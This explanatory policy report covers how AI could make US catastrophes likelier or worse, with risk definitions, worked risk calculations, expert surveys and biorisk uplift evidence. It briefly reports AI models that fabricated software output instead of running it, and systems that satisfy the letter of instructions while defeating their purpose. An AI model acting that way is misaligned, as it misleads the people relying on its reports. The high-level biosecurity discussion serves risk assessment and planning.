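# How AI could make catastrophes more likely or more severe, and how US national security planners can respond

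## What counts as a catastrophe and who plans for one

Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise the chance of a catastrophe, make one larger, or weaken the response to it. Governments planned for most of the dangers involved, including epidemics, attacks on computer networks, power failures, financial crashes and nuclear crises, long before AI mattered to any of them. AI affects all of these at once, and it adds the danger of systems that take actions nobody told them to take. In the United States, officials in the White House, the intelligence agencies, the military, the civilian departments and the states do the planning. They have to decide which events are bad enough to prepare for, how much AI changes their likelihood, and who does what when prevention fails.

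People who argue about AI often use "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" interchangeably, which makes planning harder. Officials who take "catastrophe" to mean human extinction may well dismiss the subject as speculation, while those who think of a bad hurricane will assume that existing plans cover it.

### A scale that starts from the response

*Catalyzing Crisis*, a June 2024 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts crises by how well a state can respond to them. An emergency calls for local crisis management, and a disaster calls for a regional effort. A catastrophe demands the highest levels of state response, and even then the government at first cannot manage the effects, or mismanages them, with large losses of life or economic output. An existential risk threatens to overwhelm every state's ability to respond, leading to human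 extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

On this scale, an event's rank depends on both the event and the responder. A flood that one county handles alone may overwhelm its poorer neighbour. Because CNAS counts effects that governments mismanage, a bad enough response can also turn an event that a competent one would have contained into a catastrophe. When Washington State planners wrote their own definition in the Washington Military Department's *Catastrophic Incident* (2016), they conceded that what is catastrophic for one tribal nation or local government may not be for another, and chose the viewpoint of the whole state. Federal planners have to take the viewpoint of the whole country.

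### The definitions in US law

Congress took a different approach in the 2006 law that governs the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates federal disaster relief. The law, passed after Hurricane Katrina and now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines a "catastrophic incident" as a natural disaster, act of terrorism or other man-made disaster that results in "extraordinary levels of casualties or damage or disruption". The disruption must severely affect the population, infrastructure, environment, economy, national morale or government functions, but it need only do so "in an area".

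The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 repeats this definition with small changes and adds three features that such an incident may have: a sustained national impact, needs that rapidly exceed the resources of state and local government and private companies, or an interruption of government serious enough to threaten national security. None of these features is required, so an event can legally be a catastrophic incident even if the authorities coped with it well. The CNAS scale would not count such an event as a catastrophe.

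The 2022 Act and CNAS also define the most severe category differently. In the Act, as recorded in the U.S. Code, existential risk means only human extinction. A collapse of civilisation that left survivors would come under "global catastrophic risk", the Act's term for events that significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. CNAS would call the same collapse existential if it were irreversible. Probabilities of existential risk from the two sources may therefore not be comparable.

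CNAS uses "emergency" to mean a local event, but in the Stafford Act, the main US disaster relief statute, "emergency" and "major disaster" both describe events for which the President has decided that federal help is necessary.

The CNAS definition of a catastrophe is more useful for planning because it directs attention to something officials can change, the gap between what an event demands and what government can do. The statute matters because it requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk, with expert estimates for the next 30 years and a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones. Congress's examples include emerging technologies, pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. The first report was due in December 2023. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, produced the assessment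 the following year and treated AI as one of six sources of risk. The Act then calls for a new report every ten years, which may be often enough for supervolcanoes but is far too slow for AI.

### Three test cases

Hurricane Katrina was clearly a catastrophe by either definition, although most of the country was untouched. The storm and the levee failures that followed flooded New Orleans in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people. Local and state responders could not cope, and federal help came very slowly. A witness told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in 2006 that no agency in the country could direct the response to an event of that class. Howitt and Leonard, who studied the emergency response, attributed much of the failure to officials who treated Katrina as just another hurricane when they needed to recognise a new situation and improvise.

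COVID-19 also qualifies by either definition, because it killed more than a million Americans and hit every state, leaving states with little help to spare for one another. Whether it was a *global* catastrophic event under the 2022 Act is less clear. Congress lists "severe global pandemics" as an example but gives no figure for how much harm to civilisation is significant. The pandemic was not existential, since governments went on working and economies recovered. In the first weeks, its case counts were those of an emergency, so a planner who ranked it by the response required so far would have ranked it much too low. Officials therefore have to rank threats that spread by their likely course rather than their current damage.

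A week-long regional blackout would ordinarily be a disaster on the CNAS scale, because repair crews arrive from other regions, the federal government sends generators and water, and the power comes back. It could still meet the legal definition of a catastrophic incident, because a week without power can severely disrupt an area's population, infrastructure and economy. The blackout would move up the CNAS scale if it set off a cascade in which water pumps stopped, hospitals ran out of generator fuel, phones failed, or whatever caused the blackout also prevented the repair. HSToday's *A Next Generation R&D Strategy for Crisis* describes the Texas freeze of 2021 as such a cascade, in which failing energy infrastructure combined with market deregulation and gaps in governance. Planners should therefore ask what else would have to fail to make a regional blackout worse than a disaster.

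### How AI amplifies a danger

AI can affect the likelihood of an event. Suppose a criminal group wants to break into a water utility but lacks the skill. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), AI tools speed up the main steps of a cyberattack, from scouting the target to writing code to exploit a flaw, which reduces the time, money and expertise an attack requires. An attack becomes more likely because the group is now able to carry it out, even though its intentions haven't changed.

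AI can also affect the scale of a catastrophe. If several hundred hospitals used the same AI service to assign beds and staff, a software fault that would once have closed a ward in one city could disrupt all of them at once. CNAS gives the financial example of a market meltdown that starts with AI trading systems.

AI can also weaken the response. During a storm evacuation, for example, fake recordings of the governor saying that the main road out is closed could lead thousands of people to stay home. CNAS argues that AI tools can erode a state's ability to cope in this way, by degrading the information the public relies on. Because a catastrophe is an event that exceeds the response, a weaker response can turn a disaster into a catastrophe even if the storm is no stronger.

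Risk analysts in government often break risk down differently, into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and the Federation of American Scientists applies this breakdown to AI. Threat covers who might act and with what intentions and abilities, vulnerability covers where systems can fail, and consequence covers how large and long-lasting the harm is. Threat and vulnerability both affect likelihood, while consequence combines the size of the event with the quality of the response. It seems better to separate size from response, if only because different people are responsible for them. FEMA, for example, can improve an evacuation but cannot reduce the number of capable hackers.

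AI also helps defenders, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. Planners need to estimate the net effect, which is harder than estimating the harm or the benefit alone.

### The AI terms a planner needs

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Their abilities are uneven. The Federation of American Scientists describes strong results on some tasks, significant failures on others, and a gap between performance in tests and in real conditions. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little human direction. For example, an agent might search a network or write and run a program, while a plain chatbot would only describe how to do these things. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The developer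 can train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, or check who holds an account. These measures depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, and the developer can't then withdraw it or enforce its safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger precautions.

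In an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump told the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* reports that the order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI for now. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds human ability, but a federal document that mentions Super Intelligence may be about an ordinary chatbot.

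### What makes an AI system dangerous

CNAS groups the sources of danger into four dimensions. *New capabilities* are things that AI lets people do. Some are plainly dangerous from the start, while others emerge unplanned or stay latent in a released model until a user discovers them. *Technical faults* include following the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose, breaking down in unfamiliar conditions, and giving wrong answers with confidence. Engineers often cannot explain these faults because they have limited means of inspecting what happens inside a model.

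*Integration into complex systems* is about the people and machinery around the AI. Operators come to trust an automated system too much and lose the skills needed to take over from it. CNAS also lists the "lumberjack effect," which means that the more a system relies on automation, the worse the result when the automation fails. Tight coupling makes this worse, since a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in. *Conditions of development* covers the pressures on the companies and countries that build AI, such as competition, poor safety culture and too little spending on safety research.

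CNAS expects these problems to lead to catastrophe mostly in combination, and it considers China an especially likely place for this. In a hypothetical case, a grid operator under pressure to cut costs installs a forecasting system that nobody has tested in extreme cold, and its staff stop making forecasts by hand. In the worst week of the winter, the system is wrong but gives no indication that its forecast is uncertain, and no one on shift has enough practice to notice the error. Each of these weaknesses alone might only cost the operator some money.

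In June 2024 CNAS judged that the AI systems of the day did not yet significantly change catastrophic risk in any one domain, "at least not in any obvious ways". It linked this to slow adoption, since most high-risk fields had only begun to use the technology. The models it assessed are now more than two years old. CNAS returned to the subject in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), which covers how the United States should manage AI risks. A majority of the national security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of US leadership in AI. The survey had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and it records expert opinion rather than measured risk. The 2024 judgement has to be reassessed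 one domain at a time.

### Who holds which part of the job

No single US body plans for catastrophes. The 2022 Act comes closest to a map, because it lists the officials who must take part in the risk assessment. Together with the agencies' ordinary duties, it gives roughly this division:

- The White House sets priorities and settles disputes between departments. The President alone declares a federal disaster. The Act lists the national security adviser and the head of the science and technology office.
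- The intelligence agencies find out what foreign governments and armed groups intend and what they are able to do. Congress left the Director of National Intelligence off the list, although the current director, Jay Clayton, now leads the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports.
- The Pentagon deters and fights attacks, runs the nuclear forces, and can lend troops, transport and engineers at home.
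- The Department of Homeland Security coordinates the assessment. FEMA, which belongs to it, handles relief. Congress set up another of its agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in 2018 to help the owners of critical infrastructure, most of them private companies, defend their systems.
- Health and Human Services leads on disease and medical care, with an assistant secretary for preparedness and response.
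- Commerce sets technical standards. It houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models; the Federation of American Scientists suggested in May 2026 that CAISI should lead much of the work on model security and incident reporting.
- The states and their local governments respond first to nearly everything.

The list shows legal duties, and a statute can still name an office that has stopped working. The Act, for example, still names the head of the US Agency for International Development, whose aid programmes the administration closed or moved to the State Department in 2025. The Act also gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no new power beyond coordinating the assessments and reports.

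FEMA was nearly eliminated too. David Richardson worked to eliminate it while he led the agency in 2025, but he now says the administration has abandoned that goal (Hersher 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*). In May 2026, a Trump-appointed council instead proposed a leaner successor agency, though many of its proposals need Congress to act (CBS News, *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*). In August, Cameron Hamilton became the first permanent administrator of Trump's second term. Frank (2026) took his arrival as a sign of changes to disaster aid (*FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*).

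The agency Hamilton took over is much smaller than it was. UA.News' *Trump administration considers reducing FEMA centralization*, which relays reporting by The Hill, cites federal auditors' figures that more than 4,300 employees left in fiscal year 2025, over twice as many as the year before, and another 2,500 had gone by May 2026. It also describes an internal memo of 6 October that proposes closing FEMA's offices for resilience strategy and for planning and information, and transferring the staff of its national continuity office. It is not known whether Hamilton will adopt it. These offices would be useful in an event unlike past ones, so the memo probably matters more than the headcount to a planner concerned with AI. FEMA's National Watch Center still monitors hazards, including disease outbreaks, and sends out a briefing every morning. The briefing needs to be read with some care.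 Frank reports in *Trump's disaster aid denials just got harder to track* that since May it has used "requires augmentation" for poorly staffed functions that it used to call "not mission capable".

The administration wants states to do more. Now, a governor asks for a disaster declaration, FEMA advises on whether the damage is more than the state can handle, and the President decides. The review council has recommended raising the damage threshold by more than 50%. By the council's own count, 29% of the disasters declared between 2012 and 2025 would not have met the higher threshold (WSKG, *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes*, 2026). The council thinks FEMA has taken on so many missions that it has drifted from its core role. A decent argument for the change is that an agency that spends less time on ordinary storms might be readier for a catastrophe.

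The argument holds only if states build up the capacity FEMA gives up, and so far there is little sign of that. Texas's emergency chief told legislators that the state pays $37 million of its $1.9 billion emergency response budget for 2027, about 2%, and federal money covers the rest (Texas Public Radio, *FEMA won’t help Texans after July 2026 floods*, 2026). A recent FEMA report found state disaster agencies "typically understaffed and underfunded", according to *'Batshit Insane'*, an article on the left-wing news site Common Dreams. *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026) describes states as unsure what federal support they can count on.

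The 2022 Act orders an annex to the federal response plans, containing a strategy for keeping civilians supplied with food, water, shelter, basic communications and medical care in a catastrophe. Under the text in the U.S. Code, planners must assume that several layers of infrastructure are down, that state and local governments are "largely inoperable", and that the armed forces are busy with a conflict or otherwise unable to help much. FEMA has to test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex's completion, but the Act sets no deadline for completing the annex.

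## Estimating how much AI adds to a risk

The useful figure for planners is the risk that AI adds, which is the difference between the risk with AI and the risk without it. Epidemics and cyberattacks would still happen without AI, so a planner who blames AI for all of their harm will spend too much on controlling AI and too little on other measures.

To estimate how much AI adds to a risk, planners first define a baseline, which is the risk if attackers, operators and responders had only the tools they would otherwise use, such as search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. They then break the event into the steps that lead to it and consider how AI changes each one. They multiply the probabilities of the steps together, once without AI and once with it, and take the difference. Finally, they vary the inputs, most of which are guesses, to see which ones most affect the result.

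### From hazard to consequence

Breaking an event into steps requires a fairly specific story about how the harm happens. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets out such stories as pathway models, which run from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event (a change in circumstances) to a consequence (the event's effect on things people care about). In the biological case, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous biological abilities, the event is the release of a disease agent, and the consequence is mass illness and death. In the cyber case, the hazard is a model that is good at breaking into networks, the event is an attack, and the consequence might be a power failure, a broken supply chain or a worsened international crisis, depending on the target.

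The ability counts as only a hazard, because the same model might also help a medical researcher or a network defender, and harm follows only if somebody misuses it.

Drawing the pathway also shows where officials could intervene, with each measure lowering a different number in the calculation. Early in the pathway, a developer can limit what the model can do. Later, network owners can improve their defences, and after the event, responders can limit the damage.

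Some dangers are hard to model as a chain of steps. Chin thinks that if an AI race made two countries hostile enough to fight, almost anything could trigger the war. In the 2010 Flash Crash, one large sell order and the automated selling that followed erased almost $1 trillion of market value in less than half an hour, because of interactions among many trading programs. Planners can still ask how often such events might happen and how bad they would be, but multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps would give false precision. Chin doesn't assign probabilities to any of the pathways.

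### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that, without AI, groups around the world make two serious attempts a year at a certain kind of attack. Each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success kills one million people. The expected number of deaths is 2 × 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 2,000 a year. Then suppose that AI triples the number of attempts and doubles each attempt's chance of success. In the last column, a better response also halves the deaths.

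| Invented figures | Without AI | With AI | With AI and a better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Deaths if one succeeds | 1 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| Chance of at least one success in ten years | about 2% | about 11% | about 11% |

Each ten-year figure is 1 minus the chance that every attempt fails. Without AI there are 20 attempts in ten years, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. With AI there are 60 attempts, so the chance is 1 − 0.998⁶⁰, or about 11%.

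In this example, AI adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, since 2,000 of the 12,000 would be expected without it. Tripling the attempts would add 4,000 on its own, and doubling the chance of success would add 2,000 on its own. Together they add 10,000 because the extra attempts also have the higher chance of success. An analyst who added the two separate effects would get only 6,000.

The better response doesn't make the attack less likely, so the ten-year chance stays at 11%. But it saves an expected 6,000 lives a year, compared with only 1,000 without AI. So hospital capacity that was too expensive before AI may be worth buying now, even though AI doesn't change how hospitals work.

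The 0.1% is probably the least certain input, so it is the first one to vary. If it were ten times lower, the total with AI would be 1,200 expected deaths a year and the ten-year chance would be about 1%. If it were ten times higher, the total would be 120,000 and the chance about 70%. In all three cases, expected deaths are six times as high with AI as without it.

### The same calculation with real estimates

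Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applied this procedure to epidemics started deliberately by one to five people without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He multiplied six factors: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a dangerous virus, the share who could get past the practical obstacles, the share who would try in a given year, the share of attacks that would become epidemics, and the number of deaths per epidemic.

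In his main AI scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and also helps them plan. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The uncertainty is very large, and his 90% ranges for expected deaths overlap, running from 146 to 35,000 without the AI help and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, reviewed the model and put the increase in expected deaths at 2,000 to 8,000 a year.

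The hardest factor to estimate was how many people would try, since no terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic. Righetti therefore looked at comparable behaviour. Past attempts to use chemical, biological and similar weapons suggested that about one person in 100 million would try each year, and attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested ten times that rate. Some experts in a survey gave answers up to 10,000 times the first figure, though he suspected that they had misread the question.

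Public records are also incomplete. They show about one US incident involving the poison ricin every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. He thinks government agencies with private information may be able to narrow the range for this factor in ways outside researchers can't, which is a good reason for intelligence analysts to take part in the estimate.

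### Common errors

An estimate of how much AI adds to a risk will be too high if it counts help that a search engine already gives. In a 2025 laboratory trial by the nonprofit Active Site, 5.2% of novices with access to AI completed three core tasks in molecular biology, compared with 6.6% of novices with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The trial therefore detected no added help from the models of summer 2025 on those tasks, though newer models may do better.

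The right comparison also depends on who is estimating the risk. A company about to release a model may reasonably say the model adds little risk if a rival's open-weight model gives the same help. For a government planner, both models are part of the risk that AI adds, and a series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each one adds little.

Another mistake is to treat a test score as real-world success. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI enabled people with limited bioscience training to perform at or above expert level in computer-based exercises. The laboratory trial found no such effect. Even specialists misjudge this gap. Before the trial's results came out, the median virologist predicted that 40% of the novices with AI would succeed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) sensibly argues that a claim about risk needs both a sound account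 of how AI raises the risk and a robust test of that account, and a written exam score is at best a weak test.

Real laboratory skill is only one of several factors in the risk. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. That fivefold gain raised the forecasters' median estimate of the annual chance of a large outbreak from 0.3% to only 0.7%. Test scores can also understate the risk if a model that does badly on the test is useful for a step that nobody tested.

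Planners can also go wrong by assuming that new attackers are as able as the old ones. In the invented example, AI brings four extra attempts a year. If those four come from amateurs who have a 0.05% chance of success even with AI, total expected deaths are 6,000 a year rather than 12,000. Newcomers may also be less willing to attack. In Righetti's scenario, the number of people who could engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because he assumes most of the newcomers are much less likely to try than people with a doctorate in laboratory biology. Planners can avoid this error by calculating the risk separately for each group of attackers and adding up the results.

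Finally, an average can hide rare, very large losses. The baseline in the invented example is 2,000 expected deaths a year, but a million or more people die in about 2 years out of 1,000 and nobody dies in the rest. A hazard that kills 2,000 people every year has the same average, but hospitals cope with it, so only the rare event is a catastrophe on a severity scale based on the response.

Insurers estimate the number of events separately from the loss in each one. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple insurance model in which the total loss over a period is Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N, where N is the number of events and each Z is the loss from one of them. The average total loss is the average number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. Planners need both averages and the spread of Z, because the worst cases determine how much response capability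 the country needs. Righetti's range for deaths in a single epidemic, for example, runs from 100,000 to 10 million.

### Two surveys of experts

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) to survey 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Each participant estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached particular levels of ability.

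In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. If those rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline and 14% with that AI capability. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

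The panel thought safeguards would greatly reduce the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models closed and protected them against users who try to bypass the safeguards, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. On these figures, the measures remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk. However, the experts assumed the measures were already in place, and putting them in place is most of the difficulty.

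FRI's "baseline" forecast for 2028 includes whatever AI the experts expected by then, so it does not quite describe a world without AI. The conditional figures also need some care. Most of the experts thought AI would reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040, but FRI and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched top virologists on the test by April 2025. If the conditional figures are taken literally, the median forecast for 2028 should then have risen to about 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters a similar question, the median was again 0.3%. Among the 65 who answered a second time, after learning the results of the laboratory trial, it was 0.2%.

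The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the later panel had different members and its question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. But they suggest that people who answer a conditional question imagine the world will have changed more by the time the condition is met than it actually has. The 1.5% is therefore better evidence that experts take the test seriously than it is of the actual risk after a model passed it.

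*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about AI risks of every kind. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 experts completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

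The panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new measures against AI risks. It put the chance for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, or 12% if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Even with those efforts, it gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

These startling numbers depend heavily on what counts as catastrophic. The definition covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion without being a catastrophe on the CNAS scale. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

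Saeri and colleagues also chose panelists for their knowledge of AI risk, not their forecasting records, and they acknowledge that people who volunteered may be more worried than their peers. They deliberately left "pragmatic" efforts vague, so the fall from 21% to 12% doesn't measure the effect of any actual policy. The 18 risks shouldn't be combined into one overall probability, because a single disaster could count under several of them.

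For a planner, the Delphi study is most useful as a ranking of what specialists worry about. The experts rated weapons and cyberattacks near the top for severity, and 27% named them among their three main concerns, making them the most common choice. The percentages shouldn't be used to calculate added risk, because the study didn't ask the experts what would happen without AI.

### Are the numbers good enough to use?

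Many people who work on risk think, with good reason, that estimates like these are too unreliable to guide policy. In the later FRI survey, the median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that forecasters in an earlier FRI tournament also disagreed about base rates on most of the biological questions. Experience won't settle the matter soon, because thirty years without a human-caused epidemic would be likely whether the yearly chance were 0.3% or 0.03%.

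Carpenter and colleagues point out that an analyst needs a list of the things that could happen before assigning probabilities to them. Drug regulators have such a list. They know what liver damage looks like, for example, and only have to estimate how often a new drug causes it. Nobody has a similar list for advanced AI, and people tend to fill the gap with whatever has happened before. An analyst who carefully multiplies six factors may therefore be estimating the probability of the wrong event.

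The usual reply is that planners use the numbers to compare options, and a comparison can be sound even when the forecast behind it is poor. In the invented example with AI, halving the deaths saves 6,000 expected lives a year, while preventing two of the six attempts saves 4,000. If the two measures cost the same, halving the deaths is the better choice. That remains true if each attempt's chance of success is ten times lower, because both savings shrink by the same proportion.

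Carpenter and colleagues think planners should still use numbers, though they say their aim isn't to predict the future. They note that US terrorism insurance law already requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material across part of Atlanta. They propose something similar for AI, in which one team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimates how likely and how costly each would be. The teams would repeat the exercise regularly so that they at least list more of the possible events.

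The reply works well when the options affect the same danger, but it is much weaker when they don't. Suppose a third measure would save 3,000 expected lives a year by protecting the power grid. Whether it would save more lives than the better response to the attack depends on the attack's chance of success, which nobody knows. At the original estimate, the response saves 6,000 expected lives a year, but if the chance is ten times lower, it saves only 600. National planners have to make this kind of choice all the time, because the same budget pays for vaccines, network defences and generators.

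Fixed limits have the same problem. Righetti concludes that his AI scenario would meet the $100 billion definition of severe harm in OpenAI's safety policy, since he values 12,000 additional expected deaths at about that much. At the low end of his range, 1,200 deaths, the same valuation gives about $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable, but concede that small changes to their definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. When experts can't agree on the probabilities, or even on the model for estimating them, which specialists call deep uncertainty, planners may do better to look for preparations that work reasonably well under many different assumptions.

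## Assessing pandemics and biological attack

A pandemic can start naturally, through a laboratory accident or through a deliberate attack. AI could affect the likelihood of all three, but most of the concern is about attacks, because a chatbot or a design program might supply something an attacker lacks. Forecasters estimate a roughly 0.3% yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, so the attacker to plan for is still a person or group that uses AI.

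### What an attacker needs

In broad terms, a biological attack has five requirements, and AI affects them very unevenly.

- Intent. Few people want to kill strangers on a large scale, and those who do rarely have the skill. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," the risk researcher David Manheim says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* AI doesn't obviously change this, although people who once thought an attack was beyond them might now consider one.
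- Knowledge. Chatbots probably help most here, since they pull scattered material together and answer follow-up questions. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write laboratory protocols for making viruses and bacteria.
- Materials. An attacker needs the organism or its DNA, equipment and somewhere to work. A chatbot can help plan the purchases, but suppliers can still refuse to sell.
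- Hands-on skill. Laboratory work fails often, and experienced people can tell why. A chatbot can suggest what went wrong, and a robot can do some of the handling.
- Delivery. The agent has to reach people in a form that infects them. The public evidence on AI's help with this is thin. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, tested a chatbot that volunteered details of a hypothetical release he hadn't asked about, as SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays from the New York Times. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm.

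Besides chatbots, planners need to consider biological design tools and automated laboratories. Biological design tools are models that are trained on data such as protein structures or genomes and propose new ones. Automated laboratories use robots for work that a technician would otherwise do by hand.

Chatbots can increasingly operate biology software and laboratory robots. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tests for AI agents, reports that leading models match or exceed experts on the tests, and that an OpenAI model wrote and ran a protocol with which a laboratory robot assembled DNA. Assembling DNA is one of many steps in making a biological weapon, and someone still had to own and stock the robot.

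The results with design tools are more mixed. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested 15 models on protein design software. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.88 on planning, against 0.55 for the human participants. The humans scored 0.86 at running the software, where many models failed, and some made up its output instead of running it. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, was one of the two best performers, so current agents may well do better.

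### More attackers or worse attacks

AI could increase the number of people able to carry out an attack, or it could increase the harm that an already skilled group could do. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned of both. They belong in different parts of a risk estimate because the first raises the number of attempts each year and the second raises the number of deaths when an attempt succeeds.

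Chatbots mainly affect the number of attackers. A novice who relies on one will most likely work with an agent that scientists already know, so existing tests, treatments and vaccines might work. Design tools mainly help people who already have training, who could use them to produce agents that doctors and detection systems don't recognize.

The best public evidence that design tools can produce something new comes from Stanford University and the Arc Institute. Researchers there used AI models called Evo to write complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Experts built and tested these viruses, which attack only bacteria. The work doesn't show that anyone could design a virus that spreads among people, but planners can no longer assume that AI can't write a working viral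 genome.

The developers' capability thresholds divide the danger similarly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Its "Critical" level covers, among other things, helping experts develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones.

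Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

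All of these are self-assessments, in which the company defines the threshold, chooses most of the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it. "We could not rule it out" is a reason for precautions, but it isn't a finding that a novice with the model can make a weapon. Officials should be just as careful with the judgement that Mythos 5 falls short of CB-2, because it depends on where Anthropic draws the line between significant help for a capable group and help with something novel, and outsiders would find that hard to check.

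### What happened when novices tried

By early 2025, AI systems were outscoring biology experts on written tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that it was still unclear whether novices could use these systems to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes Active Site's trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked through 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block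 dangerous biology questions. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. If two more AI users had succeeded, their group would have been ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

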